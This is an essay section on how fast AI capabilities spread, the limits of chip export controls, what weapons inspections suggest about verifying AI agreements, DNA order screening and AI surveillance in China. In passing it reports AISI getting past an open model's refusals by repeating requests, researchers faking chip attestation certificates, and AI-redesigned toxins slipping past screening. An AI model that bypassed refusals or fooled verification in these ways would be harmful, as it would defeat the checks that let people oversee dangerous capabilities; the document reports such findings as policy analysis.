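Few people dispute premise 1 of the dilemma, that AI capabilities spread as costs fall. People disagree about how fast this happens, and whether governments and developers can slow it enough for defenders to prepare before a dangerous capability reaches everyone.

### How far open models trail

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared models on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they identified the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

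This is a lenient test of catching up. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and an open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The index also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves.

Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would make it nearly eight months rather than four. But it adds that private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may lower their scores. The gap also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of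 about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from February. In the simulated attack on a company network described earlier, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It is less confident in the network result because it has few such simulations. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

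Open models were also cheap to run and easy to misuse. A long attempt at the network attack cost roughly $85 with either of two closed Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, however. It occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

### How a capability reaches more people

AI capabilities spread fastest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. One company's decision to publish can therefore give others a capability they could not have afforded to develop.

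A developer that keeps its weights secret can still lose much of its lead through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The imitator needs only the answers that any customer can get. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation helps followers catch up but does not by itself take them past the model they copy. According to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, a copy of an AFP report, Washington has accused Chinese laboratories of training systems to mimic American ones.

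Stealing a model's weights gives the thief everything that publishing them would, but in secret. Training a frontier model leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with many earlier saved versions, and a thief needs only one of these. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. A government could order a company to delete a dangerous model and still be unable to convince a rival government that the company had done so.

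Secrecy does not stop independent rediscovery. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. Companies hire each other's researchers and work on similar problems, so when one makes a breakthrough, others are often close.

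### Cheaper training

Even if nobody published, copied or stole anything, capabilities would spread because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms reduced the number of operations needed, and better chips made each operation cheaper.

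"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance each year. A company that spends $100 million therefore gets a new capability first. A company that spends $1 million gets it later, and eventually so does an individual, but by then the large company has something better.

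This is why a few developers can stay at the frontier while older capabilities spread. Large companies can also use their better models to defend everyone else, as the adaptation buffer requires. But the lead is worth less where performance has a ceiling. If a model can already give all the advice that would help someone make a known pathogen, a better model adds nothing, and followers catch up completely. A small group also becomes dangerous once it reaches a fixed level of ability, even if it never matches the leader.

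Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today, and better methods cut the necessary compute by a factor of g each year. After t years the cost is $100 million / gᵗ. It reaches $100,000 when gᵗ = 1,000, so t = ln 1,000 / ln g. This takes about 6.3 years if g is 3 and 3.9 years if g is 6. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite a finding that AI chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years. Including this improvement shortens the times to about 4.8 and 3.2 years.

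### Why a fixed compute threshold stops working

Many proposals regulate training runs above a certain size. Suppose the $100 million run in the example takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and the law requires a licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A run at that threshold costs about $10 million. The law covers the dangerous model at first, but as methods improve, developers can train an equally capable model below the threshold, and later far below it. The table does not account for falling chip prices.

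| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until the run needs no licence | Time until it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 10.0 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 3.0 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |

By the time the run costs $100,000, it takes 10²³ FLOP, one-hundredth of the threshold. Lowering the threshold to keep up would mean supervising small companies and university departments. MIRI's researchers proposed restricting research as well because of this problem.

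Some dangerous models might not need a licence even at the start. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown. Similar tools could be important in designing a biological weapon. Barnett mentions two more gaps: developers can spread a training run across many small clusters, and they can improve a finished model's answers by letting it run for longer.

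A fixed compute threshold still works for identifying the newest capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so frontier models will keep exceeding any threshold set today. Officials could use the threshold to learn about new capabilities early and decide how to prepare before smaller developers can reproduce them.

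### How fast training gets cheaper

Published estimates range from two to 60 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three or four times. A think-tank projection quoted in Kembery's *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) puts the fall in costs at a thousandfold over five years, or about four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025. The Epoch AI essay's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

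One reason for the disagreement is that developers rarely disclose how much compute they used. Comparisons between individual models can also be misleading. In the table behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored almost as high as GPT-5 had five and a half months earlier, with about one-eleventh of the estimated training compute. Taken literally, this means compute efficiency improves about 170-fold a year. But Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the comparison cannot separate better methods from copying. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models in this way, found rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, and describes the method as quite unreliable.

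Small developers may also benefit less than these averages suggest. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured gains came from methods that help large training runs much more than small ones. For a very small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the improvement in hardware. Epoch AI calculates that the study's results imply an efficiency gain of 2.23 times a year at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the cost of the $100 million capability would take about 8.6 years to fall to $100,000. However, the study's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the rate at 10²³ FLOP is a long extrapolation.

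Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data, including data that larger models generate. If so, training is getting cheaper partly because followers can learn from the leaders' models. Leading developers could slow the fall in training costs by limiting who can collect large numbers of answers from their models, but this would also inconvenience honest customers.

Most of these rates imply that a small group would have to wait years before it could afford to train a model with a given capability. Open models trail the leading closed models by only months because companies with large budgets train them and then give them away. In the short run, the spread of a dangerous capability therefore depends more on whether those companies publish a model that has it than on how fast training gets cheaper. In 2026 the leading publishers of open models have mostly been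 Chinese, so American law cannot simply forbid them to publish.

### Chip controls in practice

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips. Smugglers have evaded some of the controls. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* counts roughly six American prosecutions for smuggling. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of illegally routing $510 million of servers to China, using dummy servers to fool inspectors and a hairdryer to remove labels. Epoch AI estimates, as quoted in A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026), that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalent chips into China by the end of 2025. These chips may have supplied up to a third of the country's computing power.

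Chinese companies also had legal ways to get American computing power. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the Trump administration approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced, though not top-of-the-line, chips to them between December 2025 and May 2026. These chips may not all have arrived, as AFP describes difficult conditions for shipments and weak demand from Beijing. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, because the rules restricted where chips went, not who used them. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

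In November 2026 the American government began requiring licences for chip exports to five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It also required overseas data centres that serve customers in certain countries to identify who is using their chips. These rules close some gaps, but they are too new for their effect to be judged.

The record is poor evidence of what strict controls could achieve, because Washington approved so many of the sales. The controls have probably made AI development harder for Chinese companies. An analyst quoted by HeadTopics says training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering, and Chinese companies still use Nvidia's best chips despite the trouble of getting them. But Nvidia's chief executive argues that the restrictions also encourage competitors such as Huawei, which has brought its next AI chip forward by three quarters,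 to early 2027. Nobody knows how far Chinese models would trail without the controls, but even with them the best open models are only months behind.

Smuggling on a much smaller scale could matter for a secret project. GZERO Media reports that Taiwanese authorities charged several people over 74 smuggled servers worth about $40 million. If each server held eight chips as powerful as an H100, that would be 592 chips, more than the 380 or so needed to match DeepSeek-V3 in three months. A terrorist group would have little reason to smuggle chips if it could download a finished model. Chip controls therefore protect against such groups only if developers with the chips keep the weights of dangerous models private.

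### How long staged release has lasted

Anthropic gave selected users access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, before any other company had shown a model with comparable cyber abilities. Its lead ended on 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But both models were closed, so the companies' safeguards still applied.

Open models took longer. In June a senior AISI official said open models might be only five to seven months behind systems like Mythos (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Counting from April, this would put an open equivalent between September and November. AISI warned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would repeat such a large jump.

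Kimi K3, the first serious candidate for an open model with advanced hacking skills, fell short when British and American government testers gave it a benchmark built from 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat other open models but could not carry out the hardest attacks. The article suggests distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, as a possible reason. Presumably a model that refuses to write attacks gives imitators few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards on closed models delay the spread of dangerous skills as well as stopping individual users. But Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks, so an open model's own safeguards may offer little protection once it can carry out the hardest ones.

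Some defenders, including Mozilla and Anthropic, have used this time well to find and repair flaws, but they are software companies with skilled staff and early access. Their success is little evidence that hospitals and waterworks have installed the resulting updates, and installation was the greatest weakness in the earlier patching example.

OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers in September 2026. If open models lag by AISI's figure of four to seven months, one would match those abilities between January and April 2027. Kimi K3's results suggest it could take longer, but defenders should probably plan on having less than a year.

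### Nuclear weapons as a counterexample

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that useful technologies have always spread in the end, with nuclear weapons as a partial exception. More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, only nine states have the bomb, and South Africa gave up the small arsenal it had built. Governments have therefore slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by decades, even though many states wanted them.

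Physics helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Kembery quotes the physicist Emilio Segrè, who worked on the first atomic bombs, saying that the whole effort would have failed if a few nuclear measurements had differed by a factor of two. Nobody can copy the scarce materials a bomb needs. Enriching uranium has become cheaper since 1945, but nowhere near three times cheaper every year.

Training a frontier model, unlike running a finished one, resembles enriching uranium in that it takes expensive equipment that few companies make. A company that publishes a model keeps its own copy, whereas a state that gives away a bomb has one fewer. Barnett rates losing track of chips as difficult to reverse, and the release of a dangerous model and progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse.

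Suleyman's claim is therefore roughly right about any fixed AI capability, but it leaves out the timing, which matters to defenders. With several companies publishing strong models, the delay before a capability spreads is currently four to eight months on general benchmarks, and perhaps longer for some cyber skills. If every leading developer kept dangerous weights private, guarded them well and limited distillation, the delay might grow to a few years, until cheaper training or an independent developer ended it. Rival governments would accept such restraint only if they could verify that the others were complying.

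## What weapons inspections show about controlling AI

Governments have tried to verify limits on dangerous weapons since at least the 1920s, when the Allies supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War. Premise 3 of the dilemma is that preventing mass harm means either denying people a capability or watching those who have it. Weapons inspectors do some of both, but they mostly watch factories, laboratories and military bases. If inspectors could control AI by intruding on a few facilities and leaving everyone else alone, premise 3 would be much less alarming.

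### A United Nations monopoly on the atom

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was also the most ambitious. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how a group of American experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded in March 1946 that inspections alone could not prevent a nuclear arms race. They proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and would itself do all nuclear work with military uses. Countries could still run power plants if the Authority licensed and inspected them. The Authority would spread its own plants across several countries so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

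Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, made it much harsher. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and an end to the Security Council veto in atomic matters. Inspectors would begin by surveying Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a late stage. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would have to reveal both its research and its uranium before the United States decided whether to proceed.

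In December 1946, ten countries voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, because Stalin was committed to building a bomb and many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly.

They warn that a single case cannot show that international control of AI is impossible, but this one does show how hard it is for the leader in a technology to design stages that a rival will accept. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from the plan's failure, although some have revived the idea of international control for AI.

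### Inspectors in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a much more modest job. Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and they declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors check these records, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras. The agency must keep what it learns confidential, and people who live near an inspected reactor may never meet an inspector.

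This system was weak because inspectors mostly went where governments sent them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site. The agency could account accurately for the declared material and still miss the weapons programme.

Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 countries have since brought into force. These countries must declare much more, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes with only two hours' notice, and take dust samples that can reveal traces of undeclared enrichment. The host country may restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial or military secrets, but it must still try to answer their questions.

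Iran applied the Protocol provisionally from 2016, under its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol in 2021. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where its highly enriched uranium was. Inspections had provided good information about Iran's declared plants for several years, but they depended on a political agreement that inspectors could not preserve.

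### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers an industry whose products have many legitimate uses. Its inspectors check declared weapons sites and visit chemical plants that handle certain substances. In 2023 they confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. It can protect its secrets through "managed access", which lets staff cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. Inspectors may also have to choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to prove by other means that the room contains nothing forbidden.

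No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, probably in part because an accuser that finds nothing looks foolish and may face a demand to inspect its own bases. Routine inspections also have gaps. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause only in 1992.

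Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that the system was both too weak and too intrusive, because inspectors would miss weapons work, which can look just like vaccine research, and would still expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

### Counting warheads

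New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host could cover them to hide their design, so the inspectors learned little beyond the number they needed.

The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them in 2020, and the inspections never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine, and that several earlier treaties had already collapsed. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, even though its inspection methods had worked well without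 reducing the privacy of ordinary Russians and Americans.

### Why so few inspection deals exist

An inspector who visits a base to look for one weapon may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. When no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two states cannot make a deal, even if both would gain from one.

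In their model, one state can secretly try to arm while the other watches. Leaving aside the lower value of later payoffs, the first state keeps to a deal if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward for compliance that the deal can provide, G is what the state would gain from having the weapon instead of being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, since the deal ends if monitoring exposes the effort or if the new weapon appears. The right side is the expected net gain from cheating.

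Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. Inspectors then have to catch at least 44% of unfinished efforts. If the state can build the weapon a little faster, so that λ is 15%, they have to catch about 76%. Suppose also that inspections thorough enough to catch more than 60% would reveal so many weaknesses that the other state would prefer to attack. A deal is then possible in the slower case if inspectors catch between 44% and 60% of unfinished efforts, but no catch rate allows a deal in the faster case.

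Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

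The 1987 treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles shows how better technology can limit what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized this would let Soviet inspectors into its own most secret factories. The two sides agreed on much narrower access. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

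Coe and Vaynman also explain why the Iran deal covered reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Inspectors learn little about a country's other defences from visiting a reactor, but what they learn at a base could help an enemy choose targets.

It is hard to measure how severe this problem was in each case. Coe and Vaynman rely largely on what officials wrote at the time, and officials who dislike inspections have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their generals had resisted inspectors mostly to hide waste and incompetence. A change of leaders can therefore make a deal possible even when the weapons stay the same. Vaynman also examines how domestic political change can enable arms control in a 2026 book, described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

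The model also assumes that a state punishes the cheating it detects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, better sensors would not deter a country that expects no response. A more hopeful analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

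### Inspecting chips

AI makes the problem identified by Coe and Vaynman worse in two ways. First, the gain from cheating is larger. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but that AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. Second, AI data centres contain the model weights, the secrets a rival would most like to steal.

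Civilian and military uses are also hard to separate. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that governments want to limit costly military competition without losing valuable civilian technology. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, explains that training a useful AI model and training a dangerous one take the same hardware and may differ only in code and data. An inspector who counts chips from outside can therefore learn how much computing a company could do, but not what the company is using the chips for.

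Shavit proposes a system in three parts:

- Chip-producing countries track every specialized AI chip from the factory onwards, so that nobody can secretly collect thousands of them.
- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory, as a fingerprint of the work it was doing.
- Developers keep a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors take the fingerprints from some of the chips and check that the recorded run would really have produced them.

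Inspectors could detect a large forbidden run by examining a small sample of chips, but detecting a small run would require a much larger sample. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If the fingerprints are reliable, inspecting about 300 chips chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run. If the run used only 10 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 for the same chance.

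The company could load its full model and data onto secure computers that both sides have examined. The computers would release only a short answer, such as whether the company had followed the rule. This would do for AI what the sensor did at the missile factory. If it worked, it would greatly reduce the conflict between catching cheats and protecting secrets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large AI projects. The table summarizes them and shows how close each was to use in mid-2025.

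| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | What code and data the chip used | Some versions on sale, probably hackable |
| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips | Needed design and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing the company had not declared | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Ready to set up |
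| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the company's account | Fairly simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Already in use |

Inspection methods that reinforce each other are useful because a government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest point. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports about known data centres but only 20% of hidden data centres, it would build a hidden one. Iraq did much the same at Tuwaitha. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to check that reports are true, that the reported work follows the rules, that nobody is using known data centres for anything else, and that no large data centres are unreported.

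### What is ready in 2026

Methods that rely on people are the easiest to start. A whistleblower programme needs no new hardware, but it works only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to report it, and a small, loyal team might keep one secret for years.

The technical methods are much less ready. Several chip makers offer "confidential computing", which encrypts data while a chip is working on it and certifies which program the chip ran. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project to test models without exposing them. But Baker and colleagues expected the existing versions to be hackable, and in October 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from server processors. They then used the keys to fake the certificates, including those used to verify Nvidia's AI chips. The attack required physical access to the machine,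 which a government cheating in its own data centre would have.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a design that researchers published in 2025, would put a separate secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could check the data going in and out, confirm that a training run was within an agreed limit, and block one that was not. Engineers could add some versions to existing servers, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware, and nobody had yet shown that one could withstand a determined government.

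The 1946 plan is a warning against relying on untested technology. Its designers hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel so that countries could use it in power plants but could not easily make bombs from it. Peaceful reactors would then have needed little supervision. Other scientists called the idea impractical almost at once, and it never worked as hoped. Chips whose past computations can be verified are more plausible, but a government should not base a treaty on them before hostile experts have tried to break them.

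Checking a chip's location is easier than checking what it computes. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communications, the method described in the case for nonproliferation. Customers who want to hide their chips can presumably decline to install it. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department six months to require location checks on advanced chips before export. It would also require sellers to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with.

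Such a law would affect companies that buy expensive chips, not people who use chatbots. But foreign buyers might distrust it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a "backdoor" for tracking them or shutting them down. Nvidia denied it and has argued against building such controls into chips, because hackers could use them too. The suspicion is reasonable, because location data sent to Washington may also help American planners choose military targets, and a chip that needs Washington's permission to run gives the United States power over every country that depends on it.

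Baker and colleagues would limit this power by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. They also prefer devices that both sides have inspected to devices that only one side trusts. This arrangement is better than a switch controlled by the United States, but rival governments would have to agree on every component.

### Screening DNA without reading the order

Some DNA suppliers already screen orders for dangerous sequences, a narrow form of control that Suleyman and Bhaskar want to make universal. Screening raises two secrecy problems. Drug companies do not want outsiders to read their orders, and nobody should publish a complete list of the sequences most useful for making a weapon.

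SecureDNA, a free system developed by biologists and cryptographers, is designed to solve both problems. The supplier's computer cuts each order into short overlapping pieces and scrambles them. Several outside servers, each holding part of a secret key, then process the scrambled pieces. The supplier removes its scrambling and is left with a coded fingerprint of each piece, which a database compares with the fingerprints of known hazards. This keeps the order hidden from the servers and the list of hazards hidden from the supplier. In 2024 the developers reported testing the system on 67 million base pairs, the letters of DNA, from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China.

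Checking DNA against a list of dangerous sequences is probably the best existing example of a control that looks for one dangerous thing and reveals almost nothing else. It works partly because the task is simple. A computer can make the comparison in a fraction of a second, but an inspector can't use such a list to determine whether an AI training run will produce a dangerous model.

Screening also works only where suppliers use it properly. Researchers at MIT ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, disguised in simple ways, from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. In 2025, scientists led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. After the software makers improved their programs, about 3% of the designs most likely to work still got through. Better rules could get suppliers to screen properly without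 watching anyone else, but the software will need continual updates because the AI tools that redesign toxins will keep improving.

### Where chips differ from uranium

People who propose an IAEA for AI often compare chips with uranium. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy depends on a well-defined set of techniques and on specific, unevenly distributed materials. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium have few civilian uses, so restricting them affects few people, and finding either in an undeclared building is significant.

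AI chips are similar in that a handful of firms make them in factories that are very hard to copy, but in most other ways they are harder to control. Countries have already bought millions of them for search engines, medical research and ordinary business. An undeclared server is far more likely to belong to a company that forgot to declare it than to a terrorist. Shavit noted in 2023 that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his system needs. Some are in places no government knows about.

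Private ownership of data centres could make an inspection deal easier or harder to reach. Zaidi and Dafoe list private companies' leading role as a difference between AI and early nuclear technology, which governments funded and controlled. Inspectors might learn less about a country's defences in a commercial data centre than in an army base, which should make a deal easier unless the army rents the same data centre.

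The largest difference from weapons is that people can copy a model. Shavit accepts that once somebody has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer chips. Enforcing rules at that stage would require policing personal computers, which Howard warned about and Shavit considers ethically unacceptable. His system would therefore control only the training of the most dangerous models.

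### From data centres to homes

Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Below that scale, they warn, inspectors might have to examine smaller clusters and even consumer hardware. The electricity a project needs roughly indicates the scale at which this would begin. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, before cooling.

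The last column below assumes that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today and that better methods cut that number by a factor of three each year, a rate within the range of published estimates. It does not account for improvements in the chips themselves.

| H100 chips | Power | Where they could be | Years until the training run fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | A data centre | 0 |
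| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | A small data centre or factory | 2.1 |
| 100 | 130 kilowatts | A server room in an office or university | 4.2 |
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | A small office or a garage | 5.9 |
| 8 | 10 kilowatts | A house | 6.5 |

If the threshold for inspecting training is about 1,000 chips or more, inspectors can probably limit their visits to recognizable data centres. At around 100 chips, they would also have to visit ordinary companies and universities. MIRI's draft agreement sets the limit at 16 chips, which fit in two servers. Many American houses have an electrical connection of up to 48 kilowatts, so someone willing to deal with the heat and noise could run both servers at home.

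Registering chips when they are sold would make inspections less intrusive. Inspectors would know which garages to visit, much as the police do not search every house for registered guns. But the registry would not include smuggled chips or chips bought before registration began. To find those, a government would have to search places where it had no particular reason to expect them.

Inspecting large data centres is less useful for controlling who runs a model than for controlling who trains one. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or four newer chips with 288 gigabytes each. Compressed or smaller models can run on a good home computer. If a dangerous model were already public, someone could therefore use it in an office or a spare room even if inspectors checked every large data centre in the world.

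Baker and colleagues do not expect inspections of training to hold back a particular capability forever either. They would use them mainly for early warning, so that defences are ready before the capability spreads. Under the table's assumptions, governments would have about four years before they had to inspect ordinary offices to monitor training, if nobody published or stole the weights first.

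## Can surveillance be limited and held to account?

Inspecting large data centres affects few people. If controls on AI reach ordinary offices, homes or chatbot conversations, whether they are acceptable depends on whether premise 4 of the dilemma is true. Under that premise, surveillance reliable enough to prevent mass harm either is a dystopia or leads to one. No country has built anything as complete as Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, but smaller systems run by governments and companies have a track record.

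### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best data on whether AI surveillance helps rulers stay in control come from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government purchasing contracts. The episodes included protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. Where unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. Police forces that bought AI later hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

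It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because agencies bought most where they had reason to expect it. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which officials can't control. On days when people elsewhere in China were protesting, local weather such as thunder and rain affected whether unrest also broke out in a prefecture. An increase of one standard deviation in facial-recognition AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with cameras reduced it by about half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

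The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% interval in the main version that runs from almost nothing to about half. Beraja and colleagues also do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

They found that repression helped the industry too. Companies that won their first security contract after a period of unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control protests may therefore be funding better surveillance tools that other governments can buy.

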